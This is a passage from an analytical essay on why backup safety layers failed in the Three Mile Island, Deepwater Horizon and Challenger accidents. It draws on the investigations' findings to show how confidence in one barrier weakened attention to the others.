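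Another clue was the temperature of the relief valve's drain pipe. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open, and the pipe reached 285°F that morning. But the valve or one near it had been leaking slightly for weeks, so the crew were used to readings near 200°F. They attributed the rest to heat left over from the valve's normal opening. Another procedure required operators to close the block valve once the pipe passed 130°F. The President's Commission found that the plant had been running above that temperature for weeks with the block valve open. If the staff had followed this procedure, the closed block valve would have prevented the reactor from draining through the relief valve.

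More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Like the pilots of the 737 MAX, they had to pick out one fault from conflicting alerts. The printer that logged the alarms fell far behind events and at one point jammed.

The written instructions did not help much either. The procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not state that the reactor would go on losing coolant until someone shut the block valve. The training simulator, owned by the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level with falling pressure, and the crew had never practised the situation they were in. Yet the operators had passed the licensing examinations of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in which candidates from Three Mile Island scored above the national average.

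### Why nobody had prepared for a small leak

The deeper mistake was in the design basis. Regulators and manufacturers had decided that the worst equipment failure would be a sudden break in one of the huge pipes that carry cooling water. They studied that accident at length and designed plants around it. According to the President's Commission, the attitude that followed was that if a plant could survive a large break, nobody needed to worry much about smaller ones.

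This reasoning was nearly right for the pumps, since the injection system could have kept the core covered. But a large break develops so fast that only automatic equipment can respond, which leaves the operators little to do and little chance to interfere. A small leak puts less strain on the equipment but is much harder for the operators to handle, because it develops over hours and gives them time to intervene wrongly.

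The NRC had also left the operators out of its safety analysis. Roger Mattson, who directed its Division of Systems Safety, told the inquiry about a mindset that "the operator was a force for good", so that leaving him out would make an analysis conservative. Unlike Boeing, which gave pilots too much credit for stopping a fault, the NRC gave operators none, but it overlooked that they could switch off a layer that was working. In the earlier arithmetic, the backstop's miss rate (q′) has to include the chance that someone disables it.

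WASH-1400, a large government study of reactor risk completed in 1974, had shown that leaks about the size of the one at Three Mile Island were much more likely than the large break and could do as much harm. By the time of the accident, US plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years. The President's Commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like this one should have been expected in that time. The NRC had not used the study systematically when it reviewed designs.

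The NRC's licensing rules made matters worse. Applicants had to analyse accidents in which a single component failed, but not accidents in which two failed independently, and training followed the same pattern. The rules also divided equipment sharply into "safety-related" and everything else. Other equipment did not need to be redundant or testable, and the NRC usually did not inspect it. Both the relief valve and the block valve behind it were left out of the safety-related class, each because the other was there.

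This is a clear case of a backstop weakening the layer it backs up. On paper, each valve was the reason for not examining the other closely, so neither got the scrutiny a lone valve might have had. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident. The company did not tell its customers about these failures or stress them in its training.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

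One of those plants was Davis-Besse, in Ohio. On 24 September 1977 it lost feedwater, and its relief valve opened and stayed open because a relay was missing from the control circuit. Pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the high-pressure injection. After about 20 minutes they closed the block valve, and the plant suffered no serious damage.

The Davis-Besse reactor had been running at only 9% power, so there was much less heat to remove. Its crew also found the leak about two hours sooner than the Three Mile Island crew later did. Both were reasons to treat the event as a near miss, and several people did.

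The most direct warning came 13 months before the accident, in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978), a memo of 9 February to the licensing manager at Babcock & Wilcox. Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency core cooling, wrote that it was "mandatory that full injection flow be maintained" until the pumps could make up for the reactor's heat. He thought fuel damage would have been possible, perhaps probable, if Davis-Besse had been at full power.

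No new instructions reached the operators. Exhibits from a hearing of the President's Commission show that staff at Babcock & Wilcox wrote to one another about the question. Joseph Kelly, another engineer, proposed guidance for customers and received a letter in reply. Dunn wrote to the licensing manager twice, and a further memo passed the matter to a different manager. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, had worked out the same problem of rising water level and falling pressure. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978 and took nine months to respond.

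The NRC did no better. One of its officials pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An NRC inspector spent about five months trying to get his superiors to take up the interrupted injection at Davis-Besse, then took it to two of the NRC's commissioners, whom he met one week before the accident. The NRC published an account of the event under the heading "valve malfunction". Readers at other plants would have learned from it that a valve had stuck, but not that the operators had interfered with the injection, which was more important.

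The Lion Air flight from Denpasar also landed safely, and the report on it described the instruments but omitted the danger. At Davis-Besse's supplier and at the NRC, people did understand the danger and wrote it down, but nobody was responsible for making sure that the operators heard about it. The President's Commission gives a plausible financial reason for the silence. Utilities and suppliers often had a strong incentive not to report problems that might bring stricter rules, since it was unclear who would pay.

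Even a clear notice might have been lost at Three Mile Island. Technical analysts without a nuclear background screened reports from other plants, and the summaries could take months to reach the training department. The department held only one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere.

### Were the operators to blame?

For more than two hours, the operators did not know they were losing coolant, so the procedures for a loss of coolant could not help them. The NRC's inspection office correctly concluded in August 1979 that there would have been no accident if they had followed those procedures. The President's Commission accepted that leaving the injection on would have reduced the accident to a minor incident, and it called inappropriate operator action the major factor. But it also found the procedures inconsistent and misleading, and it thought an accident like this was bound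 to happen eventually, given the state of training, control rooms and communication in the industry.

The NRC also commissioned an outside inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, which reported in January 1980. Rogovin's group likewise attributed much of the crew's failure to poor training, procedures and instruments, and concluded that the industry's main deficiencies were in management rather than hardware. *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found the investigations generally consistent, though some went deeper than others.

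Davis-Besse is the best evidence on this question, though it supports both sides. A different crew at a different company saw the same readings and made the same mistake with the injection, which is hard to explain by the personal failings of the four men at Three Mile Island. Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, makes this case in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. He is hardly a neutral witness, but the simulator's limits and what operators were taught about going solid support his account.

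The Davis-Besse crew, however, found the open valve in 20 minutes. With a better understanding of the reactor, the crew at Three Mile Island should have found the leak from the hot drain pipe, the water in the sump and the rising pressure in the containment building. Their superiors were no quicker to find it. George Kunder, the unit's head of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and later said that he had never seen the pressurizer level so high with the pressure low. It is unclear who finally thought of closing the block valve. Frederick at one point credited a supervisor from the next shift, and at another said that the crew had run out of other ideas.

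### The containment building

The accident is also evidence for defence in depth. After the fuel failed, the containment building and the plant's pipes and tanks retained almost all of the radioactive iodine, one of the materials most dangerous to people nearby. Between 13 and 17 curies escaped, while 10.6 million curies stayed in the water on the building's floor. Between 2.4 and 13 million curies of radioactive gas also escaped, but it was mostly chemically inert.

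The President's Commission estimated that the largest dose to anyone off the site, excluding plant workers, was 70 millirems. People within 5 miles received, on average, at most about a tenth of a normal year's background radiation. One projection put the expected number of extra cancer deaths among the 2 million people within 50 miles at 0.7, too few for any study to detect against some 325,000 cancer deaths from other causes. The main harm to health was severe but short-lived mental distress. In *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history that the NRC sponsored but did not control, Walker agrees that the accident was a serious crisis without a large, dangerous release.

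Unlike the injection system, the building's thick walls worked whether or not anyone understood the accident. The building also had some spare strength. During licensing, the utility and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would not build up to a significant level for weeks after a large break. In this smaller accident, hot fuel cladding reacted with steam and made enough hydrogen within 10 hours to burn or explode, and the building withstood the resulting pressure rise of 28 pounds per square inch.

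Some of the safety layers around the containment worked less well. The system that seals the pipes through the containment wall acted only when the pressure inside passed 4 pounds per square inch, which took several hours. Up to 8,000 gallons of slightly radioactive water may have gone to a neighbouring building before the operators, who did not know where it came from, sensibly stopped the pumps. Most of the gas that escaped also bypassed the containment, through the pipes that drain and refill the reactor's cooling loop. Charcoal filters should then have caught the iodine, but they were partly spent because staff had left them in continuous use. A test would have found this dormant failure, but the NRC had waived the required test for one set of filters and had never required one for the other.

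Nobody knows how much worse an accident the containment building could have withstood. The President's Commission calculated that even if molten fuel had melted through the reactor vessel, the building and the rock beneath it would very probably have held most of the radioactivity. It acknowledged that this calculation was near the limit of engineering knowledge, and that it had not examined further operator errors or the weak points where pipes, cables and doors pass through the walls.

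Evacuation was the last layer of protection after the containment, and trust in the earlier layers had weakened planning for it. The NRC had given emergency planning a low priority, partly because it was confident in the engineered safeguards and partly because it did not want to alarm the public. It required a plan only for the area within 2 miles of the plant. No community within 5 miles had its own emergency plan, and the county plans had no details on evacuation. During the accident, officials hurriedly drew up evacuation plans for 10 and 20 miles, but did not need them.

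### What changed afterwards

The NRC's first instructions after the accident were erratic. It initially told operators never to override automatic safety systems, and to run the injection pumps regardless of the pressure and temperature limits on the reactor vessel. That rule would have saved the core on 28 March, but the limits protect the vessel, and the NRC soon modified the rule. On 5 April it told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to keep at least two main coolant pumps running during injection, but on 26 July it told them to shut those pumps down.

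More lasting changes followed in 1980. The NRC required plants to show the actual position of the relief valve, to install instruments that show how close the coolant is to boiling, and to have a shift technical adviser, an engineer who helps the crew work out what is going wrong. Plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first identifying the accident. The industry had already set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in late 1979, in part to pass on the kind of lesson that had stalled after Davis-Besse.

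The regulator changed less than the President's Commission wanted. The Commission had called for a single administrator from outside the agency to replace the five commissioners. The President's reorganization plan, which GAO endorsed, kept the commissioners in charge of policy and gave their chairman much more power over management.

In June 1985 Davis-Besse lost all its feedwater again. The NRC's *Issue 125*, a set of follow-up reviews, found that most operating plants had technical advisers in the control room or immediately available, but that three plants had deficiencies. The relief valve's reliability was still on the list of questions to examine.

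## Why did the blowout preventer not seal the Deepwater Horizon's well?

The Deepwater Horizon was a floating rig that drilled the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico for the oil company BP. On the evening of 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded on the rig, killing 11 people and injuring 17. A blowout preventer (BOP), a tall stack of valves on the seabed, should have shut off the flow. As a last resort, the BOP had a pair of blades that could cut through the pipe in the well and then seal the hole. The blades closed on a pipe that had bent out of position and cut only part of it, which left the well open, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

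### How the preventer worked

Drillers fill a well with heavy mud, whose weight keeps the oil and gas in the rock. If the mud's pressure drops too low, oil and gas enter the well, which drillers call a kick. They have to close the preventer before the kick grows into a blowout, an uncontrolled flow. The drillpipe runs from the rig down through a wide tube called the riser, through the preventer and into the well.

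The Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, made by Cameron, had two annular preventers, thick rubber rings that could squeeze shut around the drillpipe. It also had three pipe rams that could close around the pipe from both sides, though Transocean, which owned the rig, had installed one of them upside down for use in tests. These devices seal the space around the pipe but leave the pipe itself open. The blind shear ram cuts the pipe with two opposing blades and seals the hole. A separate casing shear ram could cut thicker steel but could not seal the hole.

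The crew operated the preventer from panels on the rig. Cables carried their commands to two control pods on the seabed, one blue and one yellow, which opened valves to let hydraulic fluid drive the rams. If an explosion cut these connections, an automatic "deadman" system was supposed to take over. Once armed, it would activate if the pods lost power and signals from the rig, contact with each other, and hydraulic pressure. The pods would then switch to batteries and close the blind shear ram with pressurized fluid stored on the preventer. Each pod had two computers, and any one of the four should have been able to trigger this sequence alone, but all four controlled the same pair of blades.

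### How it became the last barrier

BP had finished drilling and was preparing to leave the well until a production facility could take over. Its contractor Halliburton had pumped cement into the bottom to keep oil and gas out. BP planned to replace the drilling mud in the upper part of the well with seawater, which is lighter, before setting a second cement plug near the top. Once that mud was gone, only the bottom cement and the blowout preventer would be left to keep oil and gas from reaching the rig.

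The bottom cement did not seal the well, and investigators never had enough data to say exactly why. The crew could have discovered the failure through a negative pressure test, in which they lowered the pressure in the well and watched whether it rose again. The drillpipe should have shown no pressure, but it showed 1,500 pounds per square inch. The kill line, a separate pipe between the rig and the preventer, showed none, and the crew relied on that reading. Engineering consultants to the Chemical Safety Board think a thick fluid had plugged the kill line, according to the CSB's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* (2014). They add that two pressure sensors in the preventer should have confirmed the high reading. The crew had recorded readings from these sensors a month earlier while controlling a kick, but there is no evidence that anyone looked at them during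 the test.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reconstructed the next two hours from data sent ashore, witness accounts and a computer simulation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:00 p.m. | BP and Transocean staff declare the test a success, and the crew go on replacing mud with seawater |
| 8:51 | Oil and gas begin to enter the well |
| About 9:10 | The crew start sending the fluid that comes back up the well overboard |
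| 9:31 | The driller investigates an odd difference in pressure |
| 9:43 | With fluid already erupting onto the rig, the crew close an annular preventer, which leaks |
| 9:47 | The crew close a pipe ram, which seals around the drillpipe |
| 9:49 | First explosions |
| 9:52 to 9:56 | A crew member presses the emergency disconnect button, with no sign of any effect |

BP and Transocean both required two barriers, and they counted an open preventer as one of them because the crew or an emergency system could close it. Until it was closed, it held nothing back, so it depended on the crew noticing the kick. They could have noticed it by about 9:10, when about 60 more barrels had come out of the well than had gone in. The crew then sent the fluid overboard and could no longer measure the gain.

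The delay also made the well much harder to seal. By the time the crew saw the flow, 40 to 100 barrels a minute were coming up the well, and closing the preventer could not stop the gas that had already passed it. The annular preventer probably leaked because the fast flow wore away its rubber. The preventer's designers had not meant it to stop an active blowout. In the earlier arithmetic, the backstop's miss rate on the cases that reached it (q′) rose with every minute the crew failed to notice the kick.

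The emergency disconnect button should have closed the blind shear ram and released the rig from the well, but by the time the crew pressed it, the explosions had probably cut the cables and hydraulic lines it needed. The deadman system was designed to handle this kind of common-cause failure.

### Two faulty pods

Both pods had dormant failures. In the blue pod, investigators found missing, broken and misconnected wires. The Chemical Safety Board thinks these made the pod behave as if it had lost power and signals from the rig as soon as the crew armed the deadman. The pod then ran on its 27-volt battery while monitoring for a loss of hydraulic pressure. The battery was flat before the accident, so the pod could not open its valves.

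In the yellow pod, the fault was in the valve that closed the blind shear ram at high pressure. The valve had two wire coils, each worked by one of the pod's computers, and either coil could open it by creating a magnetic field. Someone had wired the coils so that their fields cancelled out when both were on, which left the valve shut.

Yet when investigators ran the deadman on the recovered yellow pod, it closed the ram in all three tests, though only after a delay in the first. According to the board, one computer's 9-volt battery died during the first test, leaving a single coil to open the valve unopposed. The weak battery would have delivered even less power on the cold seabed, so the board thinks it had probably already failed by 20 April. When the board miswired a valve of the same type in the same way, that valve also stayed shut with both coils on and opened when one lost power.

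If this is right, the deadman worked because a second fault, a drained 9-volt battery, offset the faulty wiring. Fitting a fresh battery without correcting the wiring would probably have disabled the deadman.

The evidence is indirect because nobody measured the battery on the night of the accident. The board also cannot rule out that a small time lag between the coils made the valve open intermittently. Transocean's theory was that the blue pod fired successfully and its battery ran down afterwards. The board rejects this theory, with good reason given the disconnected wires.

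A lack of testing left the wiring faults in both pods hidden, but the evidence does not show that the faults were a common-cause failure. Transocean's emails suggest that its staff rebuilt the yellow pod's valve on the rig, while no test established how or when the blue pod's wires came loose.

### Why the blades missed part of the pipe

Cameron had designed the ram to cut a pipe centred in the preventer. On the Deepwater Horizon, part of the pipe lay beyond the ends of the blades, where it jammed between the solid parts of the ram and kept the blades from closing fully.

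The board's main explanation for this is effective compression. A pipe buckles if something pushes hard enough on its ends, and pressure inside it can have the same effect. No pipe is perfectly straight. Where it curves slightly, the wall on the outside of the curve is longer than the wall on the inside, so the fluid in the pipe has a larger area to push against on that side. The extra push bends the pipe further. Engineers combine the two effects in one quantity:

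Effective compression = force on the ends + (inside pressure × area of the bore) − (outside pressure × area of the whole pipe)

When the pipe ram sealed at 9:47, the pressure in the drillpipe rose to more than 5,000 psi at the surface. Above the ram, the pressure outside the pipe was falling as the riser emptied onto the rig. For a pipe with a 4.8-inch bore, an extra 1,000 psi inside adds about 18,000 pounds of effective compression. According to the board's model, the pressure difference would have buckled the pipe where the blades had to cut it.

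The crew had closed the pipe ram correctly, and it had stopped the flow. They had switched to it from an annular preventer, as BP's and Transocean's manuals both recommended, but neither company had recognized that this could push the pipe out of the blades' reach. In the board's account, the explosion then triggered the deadman backstop, and the blades punctured the pipe, restarting the flow a few minutes after the pipe ram had stopped it. The pipe ram might not have contained the well for long anyway, since the drillpipe inside it still led up to a burning rig.

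Det Norske Veritas' *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (2011), done for the US government, first identified the off-centre pipe as the reason the ram failed. Earlier reports explained the bend differently, attributing it to the force of the flowing oil and gas or to compression from the pipe's ends. The CSB's consultants calculate that the flow alone was too weak to buckle the pipe, but could have buckled it together with the pressure inside.

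Another possibility is that the explosion broke the pipe's support on the rig, so that the pipe's weight pressed down from above. The closed pipe ram's grip would then have had to hold about 178,000 pounds. According to undocumented reports from the field, it could hold only 10,000 to 30,000 pounds. The board asked BP and Cameron for data that might have settled the question, but neither supplied it. The board considers this explanation unlikely but does not rule it out.

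Investigators also disagree about when the ram closed. It may have closed on 22 April, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered the autoshear, a separate system that closes the ram if the upper part of the preventer comes loose. If so, the deadman had failed completely. Video supports this date, and Det Norske Veritas thought it more likely, although it could not exclude 20 April. The Chemical Safety Board favours 20 April, and it had results from a second round of tests that most earlier investigators lacked. These showed that the first investigators had misunderstood their equipment, which powered both of the valve's coils when they meant to power one, and one when they meant to power both. The board's date is therefore better supported, but it rests on the inference about the battery. On either date, the ram could not fully cut the pipe.

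### What the companies and the regulator could have known

Many of the preventer's faults could have been discovered before the accident. For most of the drilling at Macondo, the crew used 6⅝-inch pipe, which the blind shear ram could not reliably cut, according to a method Cameron published in 2007. Older Cameron ratings had listed the ram as strong enough, so Transocean had some reason for confidence when the rig entered service in 2001. But emails show that at least one of the rig's senior subsea supervisors later knew about the limit.

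Transocean's workaround was to cut the pipe with the casing shear ram and then seal the hole with the blind shear ram, but the deadman was not programmed to do the first step. Transocean's own manual required the blind shear ram to cut the heaviest pipe on the rig and seal the well in one operation, and BP required a documented risk assessment of any limits on cutting. The Chemical Safety Board found no such assessment. The blind shear ram had cut a 6⅝-inch pipe once, in June 2003, but one success does not show that it could do so reliably. The pipe in the preventer on 20 April was 5½ inches across, so this weakness did not cause the disaster.

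The blind shear ram might have been unable to cut even a centred 5½-inch pipe. The board calculates that it could not have cut the pipe if the annular preventer had sealed as intended, because the pressure inside the blowout preventer would have been higher. The usual practice was to assume that the annular preventer would be open when the ram's blades closed, so the design basis for the ram, the last layer, excluded a case in which an earlier layer had worked.

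Routine tests had little chance of finding the electrical faults. The crew tested the preventer every week, but they could satisfy the rules by closing the blind shear ram at low pressure, which used a different valve from the deadman's. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling at the time, had allowed tests up to 14 days apart after a study found no statistical difference in failure rates from weekly testing (MMS, 1997). Testing more often would not have helped, because the tests did not use the faulty circuit.

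Neither US regulations nor industry guidance required rigs like the Deepwater Horizon to have a deadman, or required anyone to test one. In a 2003 study for the regulator, quoted by the board, West Engineering Services warned that there were "no means to verify functionality of the deadman system" and that the first sign of trouble would be its failure in an emergency. West still recommended that such rigs have a deadman, because without one they would have no automatic protection.

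Cameron's factory test would have exposed the wiring faults in both pods because it checked each of the four computers separately. Transocean had also told its staff in 2002 to test rebuilt valves with both coils on. That simple check would have revealed the reversed wiring, but the company could find no record that anyone had done it. In its 2003 assessment of the rig's major hazards, Transocean had listed the failure of a preventer component and concluded that "adequate controls are in place".

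Earlier studies had shown that shear rams in general could fail. West Engineering's *Mini Shear Study* (2002), also for the regulator, reported that five of seven rams cut the pipe and sealed in workshop tests. Once the firm allowed for conditions during drilling, the figure fell to three of six. In June 2010 the New York Times described a 2009 Det Norske Veritas study for Transocean, which found 11 cases in which deepwater crews had lost control of a well and used the blind shear ram. The crews regained control in only six.

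Norwegian industry guidance, by contrast, suggested that cutting and sealing might fail fewer than 1 time in 100. Eleven cases is a small sample, but five failures among them would be almost impossible at that rate. The guidance figure covers only what happens after someone presses the button, and it assumes that a suitable pipe is in the right position. Real blowouts are harder to seal than that, so the rate of five failures in eleven is closer to what a backstop has to face.

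### Did trust in one barrier weaken the others?

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012) that the failure of each defence at the Macondo well led to the failure of the next. In his account, BP's engineers took risks with the cement partly because a pressure test would follow. The people running the test expected it to confirm a cement job that BP had already declared successful. After the test, the crew watched the well less closely because they thought it was sealed. Everyone also assumed that the blowout preventer would work if these other defences failed.

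At Macondo, confidence in each safety layer reduced care at the other. The earlier inequality covers people who take less care because a backstop exists, which raises the first layer's miss rate (p′). Hopkins adds that confidence in an earlier layer can make people inattentive to a later one, which raises the later layer's miss rate (q′). The preventer needed an attentive crew, so a false "pass" on the pressure test made the preventer less reliable too.

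BP's plan is the best evidence for his argument. The company was willing to remove the mud before setting the upper plug, and its rules allowed this because they counted an open preventer as a barrier. BP had also brought a team to the rig to measure the quality of the cement, but sent the team home on the morning of 20 April without having it do so. The crew's decision to send fluid overboard is also consistent with his argument, since people who expected a kick would have wanted to keep measuring the flow.

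The pressure test is weaker evidence that people were relying on the preventer. The crew repeated the test and discussed the strange readings, which suggests a mistake in reasoning more than a lack of effort. They also had a reading of zero on the kill line, though it was misleading. The overboard discharge was an ordinary way to get rid of the fluid that had separated the mud from the seawater. Money could also explain some of the decisions, because the well was behind schedule and over budget. BP sent the cement team home because it believed the cement job had gone well, not because it believed the preventer would catch a failure.

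Hopkins's argument that BP relied on the preventer when it planned the order of the work is convincing, because the rules themselves show this reliance. His interpretation of the crew's state of mind is plausible but lacks direct proof, since several of the men watching the well died in the explosion and can't be asked what they were relying on.

### US rules in 2026

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over offshore safety in 2011, issued new rules on blowout preventers in 2016. It relaxed some of them in 2019 and revised them again in 2023, as Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* records. BSEE says the 2023 revision requires preventers to always be able to close and seal the well at the highest expected surface pressure.

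The rules in force in August 2026 address most of the faults on the Deepwater Horizon. They appear in the online code of federal regulations, under eCFR's *What are the requirements for a subsea BOP system?* and eCFR's *What are the BOP system testing requirements?*

| On the Deepwater Horizon | Rule in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| One ram that could cut and seal | Two shear rams, at least one of which can seal; emergency systems must close both in sequence |
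| A ram not rated for the pipe in use | Both rams must cut any drillpipe in use, except at the joints, at the highest expected pressure |
| Pipe beyond the ends of the blades | The preventer must be able to move the whole pipe within reach of the blades |
| Flat batteries that nobody on the rig could detect | Staff on the rig must be able to monitor the charge |
| No requirement to have or test a deadman | Operators must have one, and must test it on the rig and again on the seabed |

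In the seabed test, the deadman must close the shear rams, and the blind shear ram must then hold 1,000 psi for 5 minutes. Operators must repeat the deadman test whenever they reconnect the preventer after a repair. They must also operate the shear rams every 14 days and pressure-test the blind shear rams every 30 days. Most other parts need a pressure test every 14 days, though BSEE can approve a 21-day interval for operators that continuously monitor the preventer's condition. These routine tests close the rams without cutting pipe, because cutting can damage the blades. Operators therefore still depend largely on factory tests and manufacturers' data for evidence that the blades will cut.

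One gap that the Chemical Safety Board identified in 2014 may remain. A test that cuts power and hydraulic pressure to the whole preventer can succeed with only one of the four computers working, so redundancy can hide faults in the other three. The board pointed to Cameron's factory method, which tests each computer separately, as a better model. The current regulation requires diagrams of the deadman's circuits and routine tests that use both pods, but its text does not require a separate deadman test of each computer.

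Operators must also follow API Standard 53, an industry standard on preventers. A June 2026 rule, BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), updated the standards that the regulations incorporate, and NIST (2026) lists the 2018 edition of Standard 53 among them. The board criticized an earlier edition. Unless the 2018 edition requires separate tests, a preventer with three failed computers could still pass.

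The Interior Department reorganized the regulator again in July 2026, merging BSEE with the bureau that manages offshore leasing. Democrats and environmentalists objected that the merger reversed key reforms made after the disaster (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The merged agency, the Marine Minerals Administration, proposed another update to the incorporated standards in November (gHale, 2026, *Offshore Measurement, Safety Standards Updated*).

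Before the merger, BSEE had also proposed giving operators 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a preventer failure. In its Federal Register notice (2026), BSEE argues that the extra time would spare operators from bringing equipment to the surface early and would not reduce safety. It estimates that the whole proposal, including lighter reporting requirements, would save the industry about $434,000 over ten years. That saving is small given that other rigs could be relying on preventers with the same fault for up to an extra month.

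## Why did NASA keep relying on Challenger's backup seal after declaring it unreliable?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters and burned into the main fuel tank. The joint had two rubber seals, the second as a backup for the first. NASA had formally stopped counting the second seal as a backup in December 1982, but managers still believed it would nearly always work. They cited the second seal as a reason to accept damage to the first, and relied on it again the night before the launch.

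### The joint and its two rings

Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters in segments, which crews stacked at the launch site in Florida. At each joint between segments, a tongue on the rim of the upper segment fitted into a groove on the lower one, and 177 steel pins held them together. Two O-rings, rubber rings about a quarter of an inch thick and 12 feet across, closed the gap between the metal parts. Putty shielded the O-rings from burning gas at about 5,800°F.

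When the motor ignited, the rising pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it. If gas got past, it was supposed to push the secondary ring into place in the same way. Thiokol modeled the design on the Titan rocket, which had only one ring in each joint. When NASA officials chose Thiokol in 1973, they praised the second ring because it added reliability and allowed a cheap leak check, in which crews pumped gas between the rings to see whether the pressure held.

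In 1977 engineers tested a booster case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Thiokol had expected the pressure to squeeze the joint tighter, but the joint opened. *Casing Joint Design*, part of a 1986 report by the House science committee, explains that the thin walls of the case bulged more than the thick steel at the joint. The bulging bent the tongue away from the inner wall of the groove, an effect engineers called joint rotation. The secondary ring had no gas pressing on it while the primary held, so it could lose contact with the metal.

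Both rings leaked in the test. Thiokol pointed out that this happened only in the last of 20 cycles of pressure on the same rings. That was a fair reply about the leaks, but it did not explain why the joint had opened. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, were much more worried. In a January 1979 memo, they called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable" and warned that the secondary ring could come away from its sealing surface entirely. *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986), by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), records that investigators found no reply to this memo.

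According to *The Challenger Accident*, Dunar and Waring's chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall center, Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol mainly because full test firings of the motor produced no leaks. But the firings tested the joint under easier conditions than a launch, because engineers crawled through the motor before each one and packed extra putty into any holes, which nobody could do on a shuttle ready to fly.

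### From 1R to 1

NASA kept a list of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle or kill its crew. On 24 November 1980 it classed the joint as 1R, with R for redundant. In the same entry, Thiokol wrote that nobody could verify that the secondary ring would work as a backup once motor pressure passed about 40% of the expected maximum. By then joint rotation would have loosened the ring, and Thiokol did not know whether it would seal again if the primary ring failed. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme at the time of the accident, told investigators he would have read this wording as describing a 1, the rating for parts with no backup.

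People at NASA disagreed about what the second ring was for. Earlier in 1980, a review panel understood from a telephone call that the ring was there mainly to test the first one, and that redundancy was not a requirement. George Hardy, Marshall's booster project manager at the time, later said the idea was "totally foreign" to him, because the design required a redundant joint.

Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that the secondary ring stopped working after the joint rotated. On 17 December 1982 they changed the joint's classification to 1. The new entry called a leak past the primary ring a "single-failure point" that could lead to the loss of the crew. But it also said that "full redundancy exists at the moment of initial pressurization", and that the secondary ring might lose its seal only "in some cases" as the pressure rose.

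After the change, the joint no longer met a programme rule that required such systems to survive a failure and still bring the mission to a safe end. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed a waiver of the rule on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth shuttle flight. Aldrich and a colleague said that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, which Weeks denied. That flight was also the first to use a lighter booster case with thinner walls, which made joint rotation worse, according to *Casing Joint Design*.

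NASA had therefore acknowledged in writing that the joint had no dependable backup, but it then approved further flights without redesigning the joint.

### Why managers still thought they had a backup

The officials who handled the change told the Rogers Commission that they never took it to mean the second ring would not work.

Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, said that the joint lost its redundancy only if it had already rotated and its parts fit unusually badly, with every dimension at the wrong end of its permitted range. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme when NASA granted the waiver, had also expected both seals to work unless the dimensions added up badly. When Rogers asked whether experience had shown that there was redundancy after all, Lunney replied that he didn't know of any that had.

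Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who had written the justification for flying with a single working ring, was confused about the joint's classification. He said that he "thought it was already 1R", then agreed that he had known it was 1 and had hoped his test data would restore the R. His justification had cited a test as evidence that the joint would not open far enough to unseat the secondary ring. The commission noted that neither the critical items list nor the waiver included the exception for badly fitting parts. Thiokol's paperwork still listed the joint as 1R after the accident.

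The managers' belief had some basis, because the secondary ring could work for a fraction of a second. Thiokol's engineers set out the timing in August 1985 and again in January 1986:

| Time after ignition | Chance that the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 170 milliseconds | High |
| 170 to 330 milliseconds | Reduced |
| 330 to 600 milliseconds | Slight |
| 600 milliseconds to 2 minutes | Very low |

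If the primary ring never seated, gas would reach the secondary ring almost at once, while the joint was still nearly closed and the secondary could still seal it. The managers expected any failure to happen this way. But if the primary sealed late, or sealed and then burned through, the secondary would probably no longer work.

"Redundant most of the time" was also the wrong measure, because the backup matters only in joints where the primary has already failed. Its miss rate in those joints is the q′ of the earlier arithmetic. Both rings had to seal against the same two pieces of metal. If those parts fit badly, the primary was more likely than average to fail, and managers agreed that the secondary might not work either.

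### How the second ring excused damage to the first

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. After the tenth flight, in February 1984, engineers found more erosion and had to decide whether to stop flying.

The main argument for flying was that the primary ring itself had a safety margin. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had held in the laboratory, which left a margin of about 5%. Thiokol also told Marshall that new measurements gave confidence that the secondary ring was an adequate backup. But George Morefield, the chief engineer of another booster contractor, warned Marshall in March 1984 that if gas burned through the primary, it would hit the secondary through the same narrow hole, and that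 the secondary might not always be fully effective.

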